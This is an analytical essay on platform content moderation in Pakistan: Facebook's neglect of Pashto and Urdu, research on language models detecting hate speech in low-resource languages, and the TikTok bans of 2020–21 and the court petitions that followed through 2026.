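In her 2022 interview with Athar, Khan attributed the neglect first to arrogance. The companies expected a warm welcome in the Global South, she said, and did not bother to learn how each market worked or what its sensitivities were. By the time they saw the need for moderation, they could only try to catch up. She also called them "beholden to capitalism" and to "their structural racism". Prateek Waghre told Athar that the companies put more resources into the Global North because they earn more there.

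Khan and Athar both relied on the leaked documents and overstated their scope. Khan cited a system in which Facebook sorted countries into tiers. According to Platformer's *The tier list*, the tiers were for protecting upcoming elections, not for moderation in general. At the end of 2019, Facebook put Brazil, India and the United States in tier zero, with "war rooms" for continuous monitoring. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy were in tier one and got slightly less. Another 22 countries were in tier two, without war rooms. The rest of the world was in tier three, where Facebook would act only on election material that moderators passed up to it.

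Khan merged tiers one and two and presented Facebook's lack of a misinformation classifier for Pakistan as a result of the tiers. Platformer reported it as a separate and worse gap, because Facebook had placed Pakistan among the countries at highest risk. Platformer did not name the 22 countries in tier two, so Pakistan may have been one of them.

According to Athar's article, 87 per cent of Facebook's moderation resources go to the American market. The figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, whose findings Business Insider summarised. In 2020, Facebook's employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading information, 2.8 million of them on content posted in the United States. The figure therefore covers only time people spent on misinformation in an American presidential election year, and excludes hate speech and moderation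 by software.

The remaining 400,000 hours equal a year of full-time work by only about 200 people, covering all the countries where more than 90 per cent of Facebook's users live.

Facebook's spokeswoman, Mavis Jones, told Reuters that the company pursues abuse abroad as intensely as at home and has native speakers reviewing posts in more than 70 languages. Its director of human rights policy, Miranda Sissons, told Platformer that it allocates resources according to United Nations principles on business and human rights, and that even the UN has only six official languages. That comparison favors Facebook because, unlike the UN, the company sells advertising alongside posts in other languages.

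Revenue explains much of the difference in moderation between countries. Facebook said it decides where to use AI based on market size and the risks in each country. But revenue alone does not explain why Iran was in tier one, since American sanctions leave Facebook little to earn there. Racism is harder to test as an explanation because countries with low advertising revenue are also mostly non-white. A fair test would compare countries with similar revenue and similar risks, but the published documents contain no such comparison.

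Khan's charge of arrogance has some support from inside the company. Ashraf Zeitoon, Facebook's head of policy for the Middle East and North Africa until 2017, described the company's approach to growth as "colonial" and focused on making money without safety measures.

### More moderators, better appeals

Khan wanted the companies to rely less on software and hire more people to moderate posts outside the West. She opposed outsourcing the work on bad terms and asked for living wages, humane workloads and trauma support. Even a willing company would struggle to recruit Pashto moderators, because schools in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa teach in English or Urdu and, as Khan noted, few people read and write Pashto with ease. She added that much of the hateful and false material is video or audio, which a moderator could judge by listening.

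Khan called the Oversight Board a good start but said it helps in only a few selected cases. She asked for fast appeals with full information for everyone. The Hyderabad newspaper got an appeal, but the second reviewer repeated the first one's mistake. Meta could not explain the mistakes to the Board because reviewers only had to record which rule a post had broken. Without recorded reasons, a company will have trouble learning from its reviewers' errors.

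The researchers found very few fact-checkers working in Pashto or Dari, and Khan wanted more. For a post like the one about Charsadda, a correction may do more good than a removal because it tells people that the mother is alive. Khan also backed a proposal by the free-speech group Article 19 to separate hosting posts from selecting and ranking them. This could let a specialist firm offer a better filter in Pashto, but the firm would face Waghre's problem of having to make money from users whom advertisers pay little to reach.

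Her report also asks for recognition of the activist groups that do the companies' work unpaid by flagging abuse. DRF, one of those groups, supplies platforms with Urdu slurs and explains local context to them, according to Baig in *Gendered Slurs in Urdu*, which DRF published in March 2025. When an impersonator began posting as the journalist Ramna Saeed, DRF took the case to Meta, which removed the account after four or five days. Saeed said she was told that her case had priority because she was a woman journalist. A delay of several days can be dangerous in Pakistan, where a false accusation of blasphemy can get someone killed.

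### Pakistan's languages since 2025

Baig searched Facebook for a common Urdu slur against women and found an account with the word in its name and 1,683 followers. A slur spelled in the ordinary way in an account's name should be among the easiest things to find, though one search cannot show how often Facebook misses such abuse. Any count of complaints would leave out people like Saeed, who had not reported the Urdu and Punjabi abuse under her coverage of a minority rights march because she expected the language barrier to make complaints useless.

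In January 2025 Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct, and Baig notes that users may now refer to women as household objects or property. Slurs remain against the rules. Better language skills would help Meta deal with the account Baig found, which stayed up despite the rules, but not with an Urdu post calling women property, which may stay up because Meta allows it.

In a setback for Khan's hopes for fact-checking, Meta's *How fact checking works* announced the same month that the company would replace outside fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users. Meta kept professional fact-checkers in other countries for the time being, but planned to extend the notes there later. The notes might work poorly in Pashto if few people are comfortable writing it.

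Researchers have tested whether large language models could moderate these languages better. Kara-Isitt and Khosla (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, ran the comparison that DRF's study lacked, giving five models the same posts in Urdu and in English translation. Depending on the model, the verdicts differed on 16 to 32 per cent of posts, and 2.4 to 9.9 per cent of posts were flagged as harmful in English but passed as normal in Urdu. Most of the differences were of other kinds, which may include harmless posts that a model flagged only in Urdu. Translation can also make a post sound harsher or milder. Companies have since released stronger models, but the smaller open models, which are cheap to run on millions of posts, did much worse than the best closed ones.

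Training language models on local examples makes them much better at detecting hate speech. In *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, Zubair, Saeed and colleagues (2026) tested models on Roman Urdu, which is Urdu typed in Latin letters with no standard spelling. They measured performance by F1, which falls with both missed posts and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect system. The models scored 0.56 without this training. The score rose above 0.93 after the researchers used labelled examples to adjust a small fraction of the models' parameters.

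Pashto tools have improved too. *PashtoCorp* (2026) assembles 1.25 billion words of Pashto text and describes an earlier collection of 34,400 social media posts, on which two models detect offensive language with F1 scores of about 0.94. Facebook usually paid people to label a hundred thousand posts and then trained a classifier on them, according to a memo Kissane quotes. It could surely have afforded to do this for Pashto in 2021, so its lack of a Pashto classifier seems to reflect priorities more than technical difficulty.

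Detecting offensive language would not have been enough to catch the Charsadda post, which depended on facts and implication. Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues (2026), in *From Triage to Impact*, found that language models generally do worse on Persian hate speech as the task requires finer judgement and more inference. Their study covers Persian in general, so Dari would need a separate test that covers its own slurs and its speakers' politics.

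Outsiders are now less able to check what Meta does with such tools. DRF collected posts with CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public posts, which the company closed in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to academic and non-profit researchers who apply and are approved. DRF might qualify, but most Pakistani newsrooms are commercial and would not.

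## The four TikTok bans of 2020–21

Khan's complaints about takedown requests and Pashto moderation concern individual posts, but Pakistan also blocked the whole of TikTok four times in just over thirteen months:

| Dates | Who ordered it | Stated ground | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–19 October 2020 | PTA | Complaints about "immoral and indecent" videos, and TikTok's failure to set up proactive moderation | TikTok promised to block accounts that repeatedly spread obscenity and to moderate under local law |
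| 11 March to early April 2021 | Peshawar High Court | Videos "not acceptable for Pakistani society" | The court withdrew its order, on condition that indecent content came down |
| 28 June – 2 July 2021 | Sindh High Court | A citizen's complaint of "immorality and obscenity" | The court lifted the suspension and told the PTA to hurry its decision on complaints |
| 21 July – 19 November 2021 | PTA | "Continuous presence of inappropriate content" | TikTok gave assurances that it would control such content |

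The PTA acted on its own in the first and fourth bans. In the second and third it carried out court orders that private citizens had sought. News reports sometimes blur this. JURIST's *TikTok resumes operation in Pakistan after third ban in nine months lifted* treats the third ban as the PTA's doing, but a chronology by Balach Khan (2021), in *TikTok Bans Suggest that the Government Does Not See Citizens as Capable Decision-makers*, traces it to the Sindh court's order of 28 June. (Balach Khan and Shmyla Khan are different writers.)

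The court bans embarrassed part of the government. In March 2021 the science minister, Fawad Chaudhry, said citizens would "pay a huge price" and offered to run technology courses for judges, according to Dawn's *TikTok blocked, again*. By June he was information minister, and he called the Sindh order "judicial activism". But the PTA's own two bans account for more than four-fifths of the roughly five months that TikTok spent blocked.

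### Khan on class and visibility

Khan's commentary on the bans consists of short quotations in other people's articles. Her DRF colleague Zainab Durrani wrote a longer piece on the second ban, *TikTok Ban*, in which she blamed bad judgments on the Constitution's undefined terms "morality" and "decency".

Khan's earliest remarks came before the bans, in response to a July 2020 petition asking the Lahore High Court to ban TikTok. The lawyer who filed it linked the app to at least ten deaths and alleged that users promoted pornography to become famous. Khan said people dismissed the app as "frivolous at best and a threat to cultural norms at its worst", according to Global Village Space's *TikTok*. She thought the petition was really about who used the app. Many users were middle or lower-middle class, women, young or transgender, and critics saw their self-expression as something that needed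 "control".

Khan explained this more fully to Hija Kamran (2021) during the fourth ban, in *The TikTok Curse*. TikTok opens on a video and one tap starts a recording, so people can take part without reading or writing much. Khan said this design had changed "who gets to create and consume content". It attracted people whom Pakistani television shows from an upper-class perspective, if at all. In her 2022 report, Khan also noted that video and audio are more inclusive than text because they do not require literacy.

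Fieldwork in Karachi supports Khan's account of class. The researcher Sidra Kamran studied women who worked in beauty salons and shops around a women-only market, and discussed them at an event recorded in MIT Center for International Studies' *#ViralPotentials*. When TikTok arrived there at the end of 2018, the workers were fascinated, while Kamran's better-off friends had not heard of it. Later, salon owners laughed or took offence when she asked whether they advertised on it, and professional women called it "cheap". By the time of the event, she considered TikTok quite mainstream, so Khan's description may fit 2020 better than today.

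Khan argued that TikTok had made women very visible online, and that this alone offends many people. Sidra Kamran's research also found that some women hid their faces or disguised their identity while posting videos far more daring than anything on their Facebook pages. They were visible as a group, which may be what offended the critics, but many took care not to be recognised individually.

It is harder to establish whether class explains the bans. Dawn pointed out that every platform had similar videos, and the only reason it could see for focusing on TikTok was the app's popularity with the working class. Balach Khan borrowed an argument from Claire Pamment, who has written about comic performance in Pakistan. She argues that dance and music are considered respectable when the urban middle class performs them in a European style, but obscene in more popular forms. But in 2020 the PTA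 also blocked the dating apps Tinder and Grindr, and the video game PUBG. Discomfort with sex and with gay users explains the dating app bans better than class does. Neither explains the ban on PUBG, which the PTA said wasted players' time and harmed their mental health.

Khan also told Hija Kamran that the bans were cultural rather than political, based on the rhetoric against TikTok and the groups campaigning against it. That evidence reveals more about the petitioners than about the PTA. Khan said a ban on Twitter might be politically driven because most political commentary happens there. An article from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that Pakistani TikTok videos had mocked the prime minister, Imran Khan, and drawn attention to inequality.

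Even so, the government did not act as if it feared the app. Punjab's government recruited TikTok stars for its Covid-19 campaign in June 2020, and President Arif Alvi opened an account five days before the fourth ban. Private citizens started the cases behind the second and third bans, and a federal minister criticised both. Khan's reading is fairly convincing for those two. There is less evidence for judging it on the PTA's own bans, because the regulator has disclosed little about how it decided on them.

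### The case for a ban

The PTA presented the first ban as a last resort. In July 2020, according to the Digital Rights Foundation, it issued TikTok a "final warning" and banned Bigo Live, a live-streaming app. The PTA said it then gave TikTok "considerable time" to develop a way of catching unlawful videos before anyone complained. When it blocked TikTok in October, it offered to reconsider if the company produced a satisfactory system.

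Arslan Khalid, the prime minister's adviser on digital media, gave the most sympathetic reason for acting. According to DW's *Pakistan bans TikTok over 'immoral' content* (2020), he said the "exploitation, objectification [and] sexualization of young girls" on TikTok was causing parents pain. Some people who liked the app also saw a problem. Imad Kazmi, who managed TikTok creators, told Hija Kamran that users had filmed themselves catcalling girls to get likes, though he thought TikTok had since got better at handling such videos. A journalist who enjoyed the app called some of what she had watched for her reporting incredibly misogynistic.

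These are real harms, mostly to women, but the PTA's orders cited immorality and indecency in general. A regulator worried about indecency might start by removing the women's videos, whereas addressing catcalling would mean removing the men's. The PTA also did not say how many complaints it relied on. In January 2021 the Pakistan Information Commission ordered it to tell a citizen how many it had received, by province and district (Nadeem, 2021, *Peshawar High Court directs authorities to ban TikTok*).

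The Peshawar petitioners filed their case in September 2020, before any ban. They alleged that TikTok promoted nudity and same-sex relationships and caused harassment, blackmail and depression, and they wanted it blocked even for people using virtual private networks. They claimed that its use violated seven articles of the Constitution, including those that make Islam the state religion and commit the state to an Islamic way of life. They also argued that Article 19 makes free speech subject to decency and morality.

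Some of the petitioners' case is legally weak. Three of the articles cited, 31, 37 and 38, belong to the Constitution's Principles of Policy, and under Article 30 nobody can sue the state for failing to follow those principles. Article 19 helps the petitioners more, but it permits restrictions for the sake of decency or morality without requiring a court to impose them.

The Peshawar court also had evidence that a ban was unnecessary. The PTA said it had described TikTok as cooperating in its written report to the court, and denied some newspapers' reports that a PTA official had told the judges TikTok was not responding positively. Usama Khilji, director of the digital rights group Bolo Bhi, objected in Dawn's *Yet another ban* that the court had blocked TikTok despite that cooperation. When the ban ended, the PTA again advised TikTok's management to make "vulgar and objectionable content"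 inaccessible, according to JURIST's *Pakistan court orders government to lift nationwide TikTok ban* (2021).

Officials also defended blocking on practical grounds. Zartash Afzal Uzmi, a member of the prime minister's technology task force, told Tariq (2022, *Regulate; Not Censor*) that the PTA had little choice but to block YouTube in 2012, because it could not block a single video and YouTube had no legal presence in Pakistan. He also said that some cases cannot wait weeks for a judge. This is a reasonable defence of blocking a site that ignores the regulator, but a poor one for blocking TikTok, which was answering the PTA's requests and could remove single videos itself.

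### The Islamabad challenge and the creators

The Islamabad High Court was much more sceptical than the Peshawar and Sindh high courts. Ashfaq Jutt, a Lahore fighter who posted exercise videos while the pandemic kept his kickboxing centres closed, had sent the PTA a legal notice over the first ban, according to Global Voices' *Pakistan lifts ban on TikTok with conditions* (2020). He then argued in the Islamabad court that the ban violated his freedom of expression and damaged his livelihood.

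The court could build on its own earlier ruling, which, according to Tariq, held that the PTA had acted unconstitutionally by not following due process. That case concerned the website of the Awami Workers Party, which was blocked before the 2018 election. In TikTok's case, the company had received warnings but its users had not.

During the fourth ban, Chief Justice Athar Minallah asked whether the PTA would also block YouTube, since it carried the same kinds of video. In October 2021 he said the ban appeared to violate constitutional rights and asked which experts had advised it. The PTA had sworn to the Peshawar and Sindh courts that only 1 per cent of TikTok's content was objectionable, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *Ban on TikTok is apparently a violation of constitutional law* (2021).

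Both sides could use that figure. It means the PTA was blocking 99 acceptable videos for every one it objected to. But TikTok's removal figures suggest that Pakistanis uploaded about a billion videos in the first half of 2021, and 1 per cent of that is ten million. The court told the PTA to justify the ban and name its experts by 22 November. The PTA lifted the ban on 19 November.

The bans cost some creators a lot of money. Muhammad Azam Khan, a portrait artist in the town of Chiniot with 1.5 million TikTok followers, told Tariq that his business fell by about 70 per cent after the first ban. According to Kazmi, brands paid the most popular creators up to 300,000 rupees a video. Nobody seems to have measured the total loss, and one artist's experience isn't enough to estimate it.

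Some of the people with the most to lose from a ban wanted TikTok to be stricter. Jannat Mirza, the first Pakistani with 10 million followers, said on the day of the first ban that the app should continue "but with strict rules and conditions", according to The News' *TikTok should continue but with strict rules, says top user Jannat Mirza*. She said people had also used it for "hate activities". Usman Asim, a comedian known as "Famous Maulvi" (a maulvi is a Muslim preacher), told VICE that the government should penalise only the people it accused of making vulgar videos. Khan questioned the moral standards themselves, whereas Mirza and Asim mostly objected to punishing everyone for breaches by a few.

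### What TikTok did under pressure

TikTok removed 6,495,992 Pakistani videos in the first quarter of 2021, more than in any other country except the United States. About 15 per cent, or nearly a million, involved nudity or sexual activity. In the second quarter it removed 9.85 million, about 50 per cent more.

TikTok removed about 6 million Pakistani videos between July and September, according to Tariq, although the PTA's fourth ban was in force for all but about three weeks of that period. Some of these videos must date from before the ban, but many users evidently kept using the app through virtual private networks.

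TikTok also hired more moderators. In Arab News' *Bitten by bans, TikTok hires Pakistani content moderators, triples investment* (2021), Jiagen Eep, an official at TikTok's Singapore hub, said the company had more than tripled its investment in moderators for Pakistan's languages within a year. He said their number had grown by over 300 per cent, which would mean it had more than quadrupled. He did not give the starting number, so the percentage doesn't show how many moderators TikTok added.

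The company also opened an Urdu-language safety centre with parental controls, suicide alerts and protection against bullying, according to VICE's *TikTok Now Has 'Vulgarity' Moderators in Pakistan*. The government wanted further changes and had asked TikTok to drop "love and dating" from the interests Pakistani users could choose.

Khilji told VICE that the safety centre resulted from government pressure "guided by patriarchal elitism" and set a precedent for more state censorship. He added that TikTok had wrongly removed a lot of content. According to the article, activists generally saw the centre as a concession by the company. Khilji was surely right about the pressure, though a suicide alert or a filter for bullying can be useful whatever prompted it.

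### The "false binary"

TikTok's response is a good test of Khan's "false binary" argument that moderation suited to local context is different from enforcing repressive local law. Khan wanted policy to focus on users and on the effects on marginalised communities.

Suppose a woman in Multan posts a dance video and men fill the comments with insults in Punjabi. Khan had noticed that comments on women's videos were nearly always about their looks, clothes or speech. A moderator who knows Punjabi can remove the insults, and Khan wanted companies to pay for this kind of local knowledge. But the same moderator also knows that many Pakistanis would find the dance indecent, and can remove the video instead. Both decisions require local knowledge, so hiring more moderators who have it does not determine which decision they will make.

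A TikTok spokesperson told VICE that the moderators' teams worked "in line with the local laws, culture and prevailing sentiments in Pakistan". Khan would accept attention to culture, but by her own account the prevailing sentiment is often hostile to women and queer people who make themselves visible. She had complained to Athar that platforms failed to learn the "sensitivities" of their markets, and TikTok could reasonably reply that it had now learned them. She needs to specify whose sensitivities count, and her emphasis on marginalised users only partly does so.

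Khan's accusation that companies exaggerate the choice between their own standards and repressive laws fits TikTok less well. Companies usually defend compliance as the lesser evil, arguing that people in authoritarian countries would be worse off without the service, according to EUIdeas' *How authoritarian governments are enlisting platforms for state censorship* (2022). This argument can be an excuse, but the threat to TikTok in Pakistan was real, since it had already been blocked there for months. It was also hiring local moderators, which Khan said companies were trying to avoid. Her argument is strongest against a company that blames bad laws for its failure to employ Pashto speakers, and gives less guidance to one that employs them while a regulator threatens to block it.

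Outsiders cannot tell how far TikTok gave in, because neither TikTok nor the PTA published the terms they agreed. It is also unclear whether the rules TikTok enforces in Pakistan are global or local. TikTok attributes its removals to its Community Guidelines, which apply worldwide, but the title of a note on the Digital Rights Foundation's website, *TikTok Removed 25m videos from April-June over Pakistan-specific Guideline Violations* (2025), describes the guidelines as specific to Pakistan. To settle the matter, TikTok would have to publish its Pakistani removals by rule, with examples, and say which rules it had changed or interpreted differently after talking to the PTA.

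### Removals and the Peshawar petition in 2026

TikTok now removes far more Pakistani videos than it did during the bans. It removed 28.19 million in July to September 2025, according to The News' *TikTok removes 28m videos in Pakistan* (2026), and 22.99 million in the next quarter, according to Dawn's *TikTok removes over 22m videos in Pakistan* (2026). In April to June 2026 it removed 23.24 million, about an eighth of the worldwide total, according to The Express Tribune's *PTA rejects 'misleading' notification alleging TikTok ban in Pakistan* (2026).

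TikTok's total removals in Pakistan rose because people now upload roughly four times as many videos. The share of uploads removed fell from 1.5 per cent in early 2021 to 1.1 per cent in the spring of 2026, so the higher total is not evidence of harsher moderation. The 2026 rate is still about twice the worldwide rate of 0.5 per cent that APP gave for the previous quarter. Official pressure might explain the difference, or Pakistani users might break the rules more often.

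TikTok restored 519,075 of the Pakistani videos it had removed, or 2.2 per cent, after review, compared with 3.3 per cent worldwide. Either it makes fewer mistakes in Pakistan or fewer Pakistanis challenge its removals.

In 2024 a lawyer named Imran Khan (not the former prime minister) asked the Peshawar High Court to ban TikTok permanently, arguing that it had broken the promises it made to end the 2021 block. At a hearing on 16 June 2026, his counsel warned that people would take to the streets if the government did not control the app, according to Dawn's *PHC seeks regulator's response to petition for TikTok ban* (2026).

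Justice Ijaz Anwar remarked that political posts were blocked immediately when the government wanted them blocked, and the judges wondered why immoral posts were any harder. If he was right, the authorities did not need to ban TikTok to suppress political videos, which fits Khan's view that the bans had a different purpose. Immoral posts are harder to block because they number in the millions and nobody has defined "immoral", whereas an official can send TikTok the address of a single political video.

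The PTA's lawyer said that the PTA had blocked millions of obscene videos and acted against every account people complained about, but that it was difficult to stop a particular video at once. He also said that the app soon recommends more such videos to anyone who watches one, and that the SMPRA was now looking into the matter.

The court made the SMPRA a party and gave it two weeks to reply, according to Express News' *ٹک ٹاک پر پابندی کی درخواست* (2026), an Urdu report of 23 June. The SMPRA still had no office or staff in July. The petitioner's counsel had also suggested that, instead of banning TikTok, the judges could order the authorities to control its content effectively. That might appeal to creators like Mirza, but it would leave officials to decide what counts as indecent.

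A narrower restriction is before the Islamabad High Court, which in October sought replies to a petition to ban social media for under-16s, according to The Express Tribune's *IHC seeks replies on U-16 social media ban plea* (2026). It would at least target the young people Arslan Khalid worried about and let adults keep their accounts. On 5 November a forged notification of a new TikTok ban spread online, and the PTA had to announce that it had not issued the notification.
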